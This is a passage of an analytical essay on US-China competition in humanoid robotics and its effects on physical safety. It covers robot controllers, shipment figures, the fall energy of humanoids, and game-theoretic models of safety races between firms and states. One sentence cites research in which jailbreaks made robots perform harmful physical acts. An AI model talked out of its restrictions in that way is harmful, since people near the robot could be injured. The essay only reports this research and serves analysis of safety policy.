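# US-China competition in robotics and its effect on safety

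## Robots, their hazards and the claim about a race

The United States and China are competing to build and sell robots that run on artificial intelligence, especially humanoid robots, which have a roughly human body plan, usually with two arms and either two legs or a wheeled base. One worry is that this competition will make robots less safe. A company that fears losing to a foreign rival may release a robot before testing it properly, and a government with the same fear may relax its safety rules or delay writing them. This is commonly called a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers safety because its rivals do or might, and all of them end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. Whether this is happening in robotics depends in part on what the robots can do, who uses them and how they can hurt people.

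### The machines and their controllers

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or a vehicle. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, concede that the term is partly a marketing device for setting recent products apart from older robotics, but it also marks a real difference. A typical industrial robot is a fixed arm that repeats a programmed path, with none of the autonomy or reasoning of recent AI software, whereas a machine with embodied AI is meant to look at an unfamiliar scene and work out what to do. Most robots produced are still the older kind. China produced 556,000 industrial robots and 12,800 humanoids in 2025, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

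The controller has changed. A large language model writes by predicting the next token, a small chunk of text, from the tokens before it. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, produces movement the same way. It takes in camera images and an instruction as tokens and outputs tokens that stand for actions, such as shifting the wrist slightly or closing the fingers. The robot carries out the actions, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind originated the design with RT-2. MERICS lists Nvidia's GR00T and Figure AI's Helix among the later American models, and AgiBot and Galbot among the Chinese companies working towards their own.

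Engineers teach a robot a task by repeatedly steering it through the task by hand and training the model on the recordings, rather than by writing rules for each movement. According to the newsletter Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), the American startup Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. This was one of 15 chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson had set as a public challenge in September 2025. Physical Intelligence managed ten of them in three and a half months, faster than Holson expected, but its robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task.

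The dancing and backflips in the news are a poor guide to how well robots handle objects or work around people. Unitree, one of the two largest Chinese makers, trains its robots' stunts in simulation, which works well when the robot touches only the ground. "The floor doesn't do anything," as one robotics executive told Understanding AI. It is harder to simulate a bag of crisps that changes shape when gripped, or a person who walks into the robot's path. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse in May 2026, a Galbot robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from shelf to chute (the company says newer installations are twice as fast), and Galbot had to retrain it for every new product.

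Many public demonstrations also involve less autonomy than they appear to. Human operators were very probably steering the Tesla Optimus robots that served drinks at a company event in October 2024. A person off to the side steered Neo, a home robot that 1X launched in October 2025, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026). In the same report, Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense said most humanoids on view were either teleoperated, meaning that a person controls them remotely, or confined to "very specific paths and chores". MERICS likewise judges that robots in such demonstrations seldom act autonomously in real time. None of these sources gives a percentage, and the situation is changing. At a Beijing trade show in August 2026, a firefighting humanoid shut a gas valve and aimed an extinguisher without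 a remote control, though this was also a staged display.

How a robot is controlled matters a good deal for safety. A teleoperated robot has a human watching for trouble, as long as the connection holds. A pre-programmed robot is predictable but can't react to its surroundings. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model can react to what it sees, but nobody can list in advance everything it might do. John Black of Brain Corp told AFP that such models are "nowhere close to reaching the safety levels required", because their behavior isn't repeatable and even their builders can't fully explain it. Black has a commercial interest in this view because Brain Corp sells single-purpose cleaning robots, but his technical criticism is fair.

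### Two industries, and several ways of counting them

Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoid robots. Counts of them vary by source and by what is counted. For 2025, the research firms Omdia (reported by TechNode, 2026) and IDC (reported by CGTN, 2026) counted shipments, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counted installations. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites a figure for Chinese makers alone.

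The gap widens in 2026. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a shipment count for the first half of the year from Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives another. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a far higher count from a Chinese industry committee. China.org.cn's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026) reports a production figure from the industry ministry. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) gives Counterpoint's count for the first nine months.

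| Period | Humanoids | What the number measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 13,000 | shipments worldwide (Omdia) | TechNode |
| 2025 | about 16,000 | installations worldwide | Counterpoint Research |
| 2025 | about 18,000 | shipments worldwide (IDC) | CGTN |
| 2025 | 12,800 | output in China | MERICS |
| 2025 | 14,400 | shipments by Chinese makers | Global Times |
| January–June 2026 | about 19,100 | shipments worldwide (Smart Analytics Global) | WAM |
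| January–June 2026 | over 22,000 | shipments worldwide | Counterpoint Research |
| January–June 2026 | over 40,000 | shipments from China (industry committee) | Global Times |
| "By the end of June" 2026 | over 40,000 | output in China (ministry) | China.org.cn |
| January–September 2026 | over 38,000 | shipments worldwide (Counterpoint) | ITHome |

The two figures of 40,000 may conflict less than they seem to with the counts half their size. The ministry official gave his number alongside a total of more than 400 robot models developed so far, which suggests that it is a running total too. Subtracting the 12,800 machines from 2025 and a few thousand from earlier years leaves roughly 25,000 for the half-year, which is close to Counterpoint's count. The industry committee may have mistaken the same running total for six months of shipments, but that is a guess, and its report plainly presents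 the figure as first-half shipments.

Output and shipments also differ for legitimate reasons. A maker that builds a robot and uses it in its own training hall has produced a humanoid without selling one. Morgan Stanley counts only external sales and leaves out prototypes, pre-order trials and internal use, according to a news item on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). Counts can differ even for a single company. Omdia credits Unitree with 4,200 humanoids in 2025, while the company reports more than 5,500 in its listing documents. Shipment figures also don't show how many robots are working on a given day.

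The most quoted number in the field is a forecast of output from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose job is to promote the industry. In July 2026 a ministry official forecast that China would produce more than 100,000 humanoids that year, according to Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026), and the ministry repeated the forecast in October. Counterpoint expected worldwide shipments of over 50,000 in the same year, and Smart Analytics Global expected about 60,000.

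There is less dispute about the Chinese share. Estimates for 2025 range from about 80% to 90%. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, gives a figure of 97% for the first three quarters of 2026. AgiBot and Unitree made roughly three quarters of the machines that Counterpoint counted in the first half of the year.

Few of the buyers are factories. In Counterpoint's breakdown for that half-year, entertainment, research and the production of training data took more than 60% of the machines, service and guidance about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. Smart Analytics Global says that "industrial and commercial applications" took over 70%, which is consistent with Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out to perform at events, as it probably does. By the third quarter, most of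 the growth came from parks, shops and other public venues. ITHome reports that the Chimelong theme parks expected to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. So the general public, including children, is encountering humanoids before many trained workers do so from behind safety barriers.

China and the United States have complementary strengths in robotics. China has the factories, and the suppliers of batteries, sensors and motors that grew up around its electric car industry. MERICS puts the price of Unitree's G1 at about €11,650, compared with €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus and more than €120,000 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas, although the G1 is much smaller. The United States leads in AI models, chips and software, and most of the large Chinese makers build on Nvidia's products. *China leading in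 global robotics race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Jeff Burnstein, who heads the American trade association A3, described the same division between hardware and software to the state-run Global Times and called the contest "still wide open".

### Three meanings of "safety"

People debating this rivalry use "safety" to mean at least three different things. Physical safety means freedom from injury caused by a robot's force, fall or movement. Cybersecurity means protecting a robot and its data from unauthorised access or control. National security means protecting a state from espionage, sabotage, military threats and dependence on a rival's supplies.

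Physical safety, cybersecurity and national security overlap. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which attackers made robots perform harmful physical acts by using jailbreaks, prompts that talk a language model out of its restrictions, so a security flaw can cause physical injury. A flaw that lets a foreign service watch through a robot's cameras also threatens national security. But a measure aimed at one of these problems does not necessarily help with the others. Washington restricted new foreign-made robots in July 2026, and Beijing announced export licences for advanced humanoids in November. Both cited national security, but neither step makes robots less likely to fall on people. A buyer who switches from a Chinese humanoid to an American one may be better protected from espionage but get a robot with worse balance.

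Anyone who claims that US-China rivalry erodes or improves robot safety needs to specify whether they mean physical safety or security, because the competition could produce many new security rules without changing physical safety.

### Why a humanoid is hard to stop

Industrial safety relies heavily on the protective stop, a commanded halt meant to put a machine in a state where it cannot hurt anyone. This is usually simple for an arm bolted to the floor. The controller cuts power to the motors, brakes clamp the joints, and the arm stays in place.

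A two-legged robot is dynamically stable, meaning it stays upright only while its motors correct its balance many times a second. If a stop cuts the power, the robot falls. Locking the joints doesn't prevent this, because a rigid robot halfway through a step also topples. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* notes that the fall of a 150-pound (68 kg) humanoid could do more harm than whatever prompted the stop. The article comes from a vendor, but the physics is easy to check.

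The energy available in a fall is the robot's mass times gravitational acceleration times the height of its centre of mass:

E = m × g × h

A small humanoid of 35 kg with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor can release at most 35 × 9.81 × 0.7, or about 240 joules, when it falls. For one of 70 kg with its centre of mass at 0.9 m, the figure is 70 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 620 joules, roughly the energy of a 25 kg bag of cement dropped from two and a half metres. The centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still perhaps 10 cm up, so the totals fall to around 205 and 550 joules, and only part of that would go into a person standing in the way. But the top of a toppling body moves faster than its middle. If the larger robot falls like a stiff, uniform rod 1.8 m long, pivoting at its feet, its head reaches the floor at √(3 × g × 1.8), about 7.3 metres per second or 26 km/h.

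A software speed limit doesn't change these numbers, because the energy comes from gravity. Engineers can have the robot crouch, kneel or sit before the power goes off, so that the motors absorb most of the energy on the way down. But the robot then needs working motors, sensors, battery and controller to reach a safe state, and a fault in one of those may be the reason for the stop. Backup systems help, but they add weight, cost and development time. A robot with a broad wheeled base can stand without balancing, which avoids much of the problem, but it can't climb stairs.

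Tech Briefs reports a further difficulty described by the roboticist Melonee Wise. Mobile warehouse robots stay safe mainly by keeping their distance and stopping when a person comes too close, but the whole value of a humanoid is in touching things.

### The claim, taken apart

The claim that rivalry between the United States and China lowers robot safety is a chain of four separate claims:

1. The rivalry raises the value of speed to companies or governments.
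2. They buy the speed with safety.
3. The rival responds in kind.
4. The result is worse than it would have been without the rivalry.

All four have to be true. Someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the chance of all four at about 24%.

The claim that the rivalry rewards speed has the most support. In *The Deployment Gap*, a Wilson Center essay, Cheung (2026) argues that the country that deploys useful robots and learns from them fastest will lead. Deployment yields data, data improves the models, and better robots attract more customers. China acts as though this were true. In June 2026 two of its central agencies launched a national drive to move humanoids into real workplaces, which aims to identify more than 100 high-value applications by the end of the year, with state-owned enterprises as early customers. Still, the learning loop may be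 weaker than Cheung supposes. MERICS notes that robot data is hard to share because hardware and software differ so much between makers. If so, data from AgiBot's or Tesla's robots helps that company much more than it helps its country as a whole.

Developing robots faster doesn't always make them less safe. A humanoid that keeps falling over is dangerous and useless, so up to a point the engineering needed to sell it also protects the people near it. China's June programme calls for evaluations of safety and reliability as well as productivity. Speed and safety conflict more over precautions a buyer can't see, such as a backup controller that takes over once in ten thousand hours or another six months of testing.

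A rival will match a lower safety standard only if it notices the standard and gains something by matching it. China accounts for 97% of shipments, so a Chinese company is most likely to lose its next order to another Chinese company. An American firm might do better by advertising its robots as safer. That would be a race to the top, in which competitors raise safety to win buyers, markets or influence over the rules.

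The last claim, that the rivalry worsens safety, is the hardest to test because no one can observe how safe robots would be without the rivalry. Even if safety is poor during the rivalry, something else may be the cause.

It also matters whether companies or governments are said to be lowering safety standards. A company can skip tests, ship a product with a known fault or overrule its own engineers, all of which leave evidence in documents, injuries and the accounts of former staff. A government can weaken a rule, which is public, or withhold one, which leaves almost no evidence. Either can happen without the other, since a government may tighten its rules while companies rush, or companies may keep to a careful standard that no law requires. In China, the roles of company and government are harder to separate because the state also arranges the companies' customers.

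At least two other explanations would account for much the same evidence. The most obvious is ordinary commercial competition. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, and MERICS describes many companies fighting a price war and losing money in a business that isn't fully ready for the market. These companies would be under pressure to hurry even if the United States had no robot industry. Another explanation is that the technology is immature, so even a careful developer with no rivals could not yet make a humanoid driven by a vision-language-action (VLA) model reliably safe around people.

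Rule-making is also slow. When experts proposed a safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots, BSI, the British standards body, recorded that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had none published or in development, and that the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not address the hazards. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta, a supplier that takes part in it. The ISO text is now a committee draft, and it covers industrial environments, not theme parks. Meanwhile, worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those in the same months of 2025. This gap opens whenever a product spreads faster than its standards are written, whether or not there is a foreign rival.

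The explanations lead to some different predictions. If commerce is the cause, Chinese makers should cut corners as readily when competing with each other as when competing with Americans, and so should companies in industries with no geopolitical contest. If the technology is to blame, careful and careless firms should have similar faults, and the faults should shrink as the machines improve. If slow rule-making is the cause, countries outside the race should have the same gaps in their rules. Strong evidence that the rivalry itself is to blame would be a company or government that relaxed a safeguard and gave the other country as its reason, or one whose standards dropped when the rivalry intensified while those of comparable firms or countries outside it did not.

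## Formal models of safety in a race

The claim that rivalry lowers robot safety has four links, and game theorists have built models in which all four hold at once. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A modeller specifies what each competitor wants, knows and can do, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. None of the models below was designed for robotics. Most describe laboratories or states racing to develop very powerful AI or a new weapon, so their relevance here depends on which of their assumptions also hold for robotics.

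### Skill, caution and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a short model on which much of the later work builds. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so they count against its score:

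score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 (whoever causes it) and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The ceiling μ determines how much skill matters. If μ is 10, a weak team can rarely catch a strong one by dropping its precautions. If μ is 0.1, the teams are almost equally skilled and the least careful one usually wins.

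In the simplest case no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose a team lowers s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams, the chance of disaster is now ε higher. The gain equals the cost when

s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. Below 1, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the safety level.

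Knowledge changes the calculation. A team that knows only its own capability will be careful if it is strong and gamble if it is weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader looks at its margin over the second team and sets its safety level at that margin divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a comfortable margin can afford precautions, while one with a rival just behind it drops nearly all of them. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

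| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity usually make disaster more likely, as expected, but more surprisingly, so does more information. However, when enmity and the importance of skill (μ) are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner can then be reckless only if every team is weak.

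Two of the assumptions are strong. The first is that the competitor with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. The second, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, is that a disaster hurts all competitors equally. This fits a global catastrophe much better than an injury to one person.

### Luck, and the danger from whoever is behind

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck back in. Two states compete, and the one with the better score only has a better chance:

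chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10. Under most conditions, disaster becomes more likely as m rises, because when m is low the outcome depends more on luck and a state gains little by cutting corners.

Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and ease off, or find that they are close and drop their precautions. In simulations with high enmity, public information was the safer condition when decisiveness (m) was below 6 and the more dangerous one when it was above 6.

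The same authors illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while it had 40. They chose this case to illustrate the model, so it doesn't test the model. In robotics, a staged demonstration with a hidden operator can similarly persuade a foreign rival that it is further behind than it is.

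In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, enmity depends partly on how much the technology is worth. States developing the next fighter jet are unlikely to take many safety risks, even against a bitter enemy, because they lose little by coming second. A government that sees humanoid robots as useful machinery is therefore likely to take fewer safety risks than one that thinks they will decide who leads the world economy.

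*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait. Each state decides whether to deploy a technology before it has learned how to minimise the risks, which both sides share. Emery-Xu and colleagues, describing this line of work as it stood in 2021, say that the race unfolds over time and that each side knows the other's research capability. The result depends on the state that is behind. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys early as a gamble, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. This second case is nearly the reverse of the public case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a close race is the most dangerous kind. Both results are correct under their assumptions, so a narrowing gap is not by itself good or bad for safety.

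*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that safety research can lead to more accidents, an effect known as risk compensation. Suppose a powerful version of a machine has a 20% chance of causing a serious accident, so makers sell a weaker version with a 5% chance instead. If engineers then cut the powerful version's risk to 10% and everyone switches to it, the accident rate doubles even though the technology has improved. Something similar could happen with humanoids if better balance control encouraged makers to sell heavier robots for crowded places.

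### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single decision with a race of many rounds. Teams earn a little in each round from intermediate products, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. A safe team pays extra and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team moves at a higher speed v but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. The probability of a setback is p if the team is unsafe throughout. If inspectors catch an unsafe team, it earns nothing that round. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Teams adopt the strategies of those doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium, so the model shows which behaviour spreads.

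When the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way, two thresholds describe the outcome. Two unsafe teams finish v times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its gains only with probability 1 − p. Both would do better being safe if v × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/v

Safe behaviour needs a higher risk than this to spread. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets all of it against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, in each case v times as fast and with probability 1 − p. Adding up the two cases for each, safety spreads only if 1/2 is greater than v × (1 − p) × 3/2, or

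p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams are careful without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, all teams would gain from being careful but end up unsafe, so a safety rule helps. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that haste is better for the teams as a whole and that a safety rule would only hold them back. With more than two teams, the range between the thresholds widens.

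In a long race, by contrast, the earnings in each round matter more than the distant prize, and safe teams usually do well. A zone of conflict remains, but the problem can be reversed, with teams more careful than is good for them collectively. The model defines welfare as the racers' average payoff, so an injury to a child knocked over by a robot in a shopping centre counts only if the maker pays for it. Counting bystanders would shrink the zone in which haste is desirable.

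Han's group later modelled penalties for unsafe behaviour. According to their overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing all unsafe behaviour can suppress useful innovation, while punishing only those who break a voluntary safety commitment reduces unsafe behaviour without suppressing innovation.

### A worked example: two firms, careful or hasty

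A smaller game with invented numbers makes it easier to see what each remedy does. Two robot firms compete for a contract worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, each wins with probability 0.5. A hasty firm beats a careful one with probability 0.8. The winner then has an accident with probability 0.2 if it was hasty or 0.02 if it was careful, and an accident costs it L.

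At L = 100, a win is worth 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 98 to a careful firm and 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 80 to a hasty one. At L = 400, it is worth 92 to the careful firm and 20 to the hasty one. Each firm's expected payoff is the value of a win multiplied by its chance of winning. In the last column, each firm also loses 50 if its rival wins.

| Own choice, rival's choice | L = 100 | L = 400 | L = 400, and 50 lost if the rival wins |
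|---|---|---|---|
| careful, careful | 0.5 × 98 = 49 | 0.5 × 92 = 46 | 46 − 25 = 21 |
| hasty, careful | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| careful, hasty | 0.2 × 98 = 19.6 | 0.2 × 92 = 18.4 | 18.4 − 40 = −21.6 |
| hasty, hasty | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 10 − 25 = −15 |

At L = 100, haste is the best choice whatever the rival does. A hasty firm earns 64 against a careful rival, where a careful firm would earn 49, and 40 against a hasty rival, where a careful firm would earn 19.6. Both firms therefore choose haste and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 49 each if both had been careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At L = 400, care is always the best choice, earning 46 rather than 16 against a careful rival and 18.4 rather than 10 against a hasty one. If L is still 400 but each firm also loses 50 when its rival wins, care is the better reply to care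 (21 against 6) and haste is the better reply to haste (−15 against −21.6). There are then two stable outcomes, one where both firms are careful and one where both are hasty.

The general rule is simple. Call the prize V and the extra loss from a rival's victory R. Haste always raises a firm's chance of winning by 0.3, which is worth 0.3 × (V + R). It also raises the expected accident bill, by 0.15 × L against a careful rival and 0.096 × L against a hasty one. So care is the better choice when

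L > 2 × (V + R) against a careful rival

L > 3.125 × (V + R) against a hasty rival

**Liability**, the legal duty to pay for harm, raises L. Raising L from 100 to 400 costs two careful firms only 3 each but costs two hasty firms 30 each, so it strengthens the incentive to be careful at little cost to firms that already are. However, L depends on what a firm expects to pay, which may be much less than the harm. If victims recover only a quarter of their losses, an accident that does 400 of harm has the same effect on the firm as L = 100. The same is true if the firm has assets of only 100, because it can't pay more than it has. Even a strict liability law might not deter the loss-making Chinese humanoid makers unless they also had to carry insurance, at a price that depended on how careful they were.

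*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the idea to nations racing towards artificial general intelligence. Large enough liability removes the incentive to deploy first, and sharing the prize weakens it by making victory less valuable. Similarly, a smaller V lowers both thresholds in the two-firm game.

Rivalry, represented by R, can change firms' behaviour only when liability (L) is in a middle range. With V = 100 and R = 50, that range runs from L = 200 to about L = 469. Firms are hasty below it and careful above it, with or without R. It is also difficult to blame haste on geopolitics, because V and R appear in the formulas only as a sum. A firm that dreads a Chinese or American victory behaves exactly like one that stands to make more money, so its motive can't be inferred from its behaviour.

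**Assurance** means giving a firm good reason to believe that its rival will be careful, for example through inspections or shared test results. In the last column of the table, a firm does better to choose care if it thinks the chance of a careful rival is above about 31%. At L = 100, assurance doesn't help, because even a firm certain that its rival would be careful would choose haste and earn 64. Changing that would take a rule binding both firms, or more liability.

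In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same three regions in a much more detailed model, where two firms advance while safety knowledge grows at its own pace. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and restraint is the only one when the risk is high. In between, both are possible, and restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide their progress. *The IAEA Solution* describes one way to support restraint between states, in which the leader shares some discoveries in return for the laggard's promise to avoid one kind of technology.

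One firm reduces the risk of an accident only a little by being careful alone. At L = 100, the chance of an accident is 20% if both firms are hasty and 2% if both are careful. If only one is careful, it is 16.4%, because the hasty firm usually wins.

### Competition between regulators

Governments can face the same dilemma. If a safety rule raises costs and companies can move, a government that relaxes the rule attracts factories from its neighbours. The neighbours then relax their rules to win the factories back, and all of them end up with weaker rules and no extra factories. The usual American example is company law. States compete for registrations and the fees they bring, and Delaware has attracted most of the large companies, though scholars still disagree about whether its rules are lax or just efficient.

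The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern in *Trading Up* (1995) and named it the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers wouldn't abandon such a large market, so they built cars that met the limits and then had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere. Congress later tightened the national standards, and German carmakers that already sold in California supported stricter rules in Europe.

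Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, made a similar argument about the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that a market can export its rules if it is large and its regulators are willing and able to enforce strict rules. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving, as when the rules protect consumers who stay where they are. Finally, it must be cheaper for a company to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make separate versions of its product. Companies that have adopted the rule may then lobby their own governments to impose it on their domestic competitors.

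A country's rules about how factories operate bind only the factories there, so a company can avoid them by relocating, whereas its rules about products bind everyone who sells there. Robot safety rules are mostly about products, so a government that weakens them helps importers as much as its own makers. It might still gain by letting robots into streets and shops early, if its own companies are the ones that learn from the experience.

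Suppose a strict market requires a better braking system that adds €400 to the cost of each robot, and a maker sells 2,000 robots there and 10,000 elsewhere. Fitting the brakes to every robot would cost €4 million more than fitting them only where they are required. If a second design would cost more than that, the maker saves money by giving all buyers the better brakes. But a maker can set a lower speed limit in software for one country at almost no cost. Strict rules in one market will therefore probably do more to improve the hardware of robots sold elsewhere than their software settings.

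The European Union's machinery law could have this effect on safety, but only if makers want to sell large numbers of humanoids in Europe. The American market will have less of this effect on Chinese companies now that the United States restricts new foreign-made robots, because a maker that can't sell in a country has no reason to meet its safety standards. Security restrictions may therefore weaken one of the few incentives to make robots physically safer.

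### How well robots fit the assumptions

No company is about to win the whole robotics market, and with so many makers, a firm that loses one order can compete for the next. This is closer to the long race modelled by Han and colleagues, in which steady earnings make care over safety worthwhile, than to a sprint for a single prize. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), from the same line of research, suggests applying its conclusions to other technologies, especially those where the winner takes everything, which is not the case in robotics. In the price war, though, a company that expects to run out of money next year has little use for a good reputation in three years' time, and may treat one large order as the final prize.

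The harm from an unsafe robot is also more local than the harm feared in a race to build frontier AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for AI laboratories to hurry. Each wants to beat the others, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates for all of them. A falling humanoid hurts someone nearby, often a customer or a customer's employee, rather than destroying its maker's competitors. The maker may lose the account, which gives it a reason for care that is missing from a race to a global disaster. But the buyer is often not the person at risk, as when a theme park chooses a robot that visitors stand next to. Robot makers also share a smaller danger, since one bad accident could frighten buyers away from every brand or bring in strict rules for the whole industry.

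According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When a robot falls over in public, the harm is concentrated, immediate and easy to trace, and a video of it may reach millions of people. Rare failures are much harder for buyers to judge. By a statistical rule of thumb, being 95% confident that something happens less than once in N hours takes about 3 × N hours without seeing it. A fleet of 100 robots working eight hours a day would need 38 days without a serious injury to show that such injuries happen less than once in 10,000 hours, and more than ten years to show that they happen less than once in a million hours. Buyers can therefore quickly punish makers of clumsy robots, but they can't tell which makers prepare for rare faults.

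Early deployment data has the opposite effect. If Cheung is right about its value, winning a contract now also improves a firm's chance of winning later ones. In the two-firm game, this makes V larger, so firms need more liability to keep them careful. It also makes the race more decisive over time, because a small early lead grows. However, an accident that takes a whole fleet out of service would also stop the flow of data, so a firm with this advantage has more to lose.

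Competition can also raise safety directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider whose product several firms build on, much as many robot makers use Nvidia's models and chips. In the model, competing firms generally invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise the industry's profits. But tougher competition also reduces those profits, which leaves firms with less to invest. A price war among unprofitable robot makers looks like an extreme case of this.

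### What the models can establish

A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. The two-firm game shows that competitors can end up less safe than they would like even if neither is wicked or foolish. It also shows that a race to the bottom isn't inevitable, since the same two firms are careful when their losses from accidents are large enough. Anyone who claims that such a race is inevitable therefore has to specify the values they are assuming.

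Gan estimates that three racing AI laboratories would get through a critical period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Gan took the 18 months from another group's scenario and assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research. Impatience and the shared danger accounted for less than a tenth of the incentive needed for that share, so Gan set the strength of competition to account for the rest. Competition's large role in the results is therefore partly an assumption. Gan calls the figures illustrative and tests other values.

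The models also assume that people respond to incentives as the mathematics requires. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this assumption with 338 participants, who played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money but also a growing risk of a setback, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants were no safer when the cap was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

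Participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, which supports the claim that rivals match each other's lower standards. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their main predictions had failed, so the result needs to be replicated. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker, because the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Unlike robot makers, the participants also didn't have to answer to engineers, insurers or courts.

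## Measured effects of competition on safety in other fields

No one seems to have measured how rivalry between countries affects robot safety. Researchers have measured how competition affects scientific work, factory injuries, airline accidents and labour standards. The space race also led to two fatal accidents that each side investigated. Most of these cases show whether competitors give up safety or quality under pressure, but few show whether a rival then does the same. Only the space race involved two hostile states.

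### Rushed protein structures

The best evidence comes from structural biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Two laboratories sometimes work on the same protein, and the first to publish gets more of the credit. The archive scores every structure on objective measures, such as how much fine detail the data show. These scores let Hill and Stein measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein.

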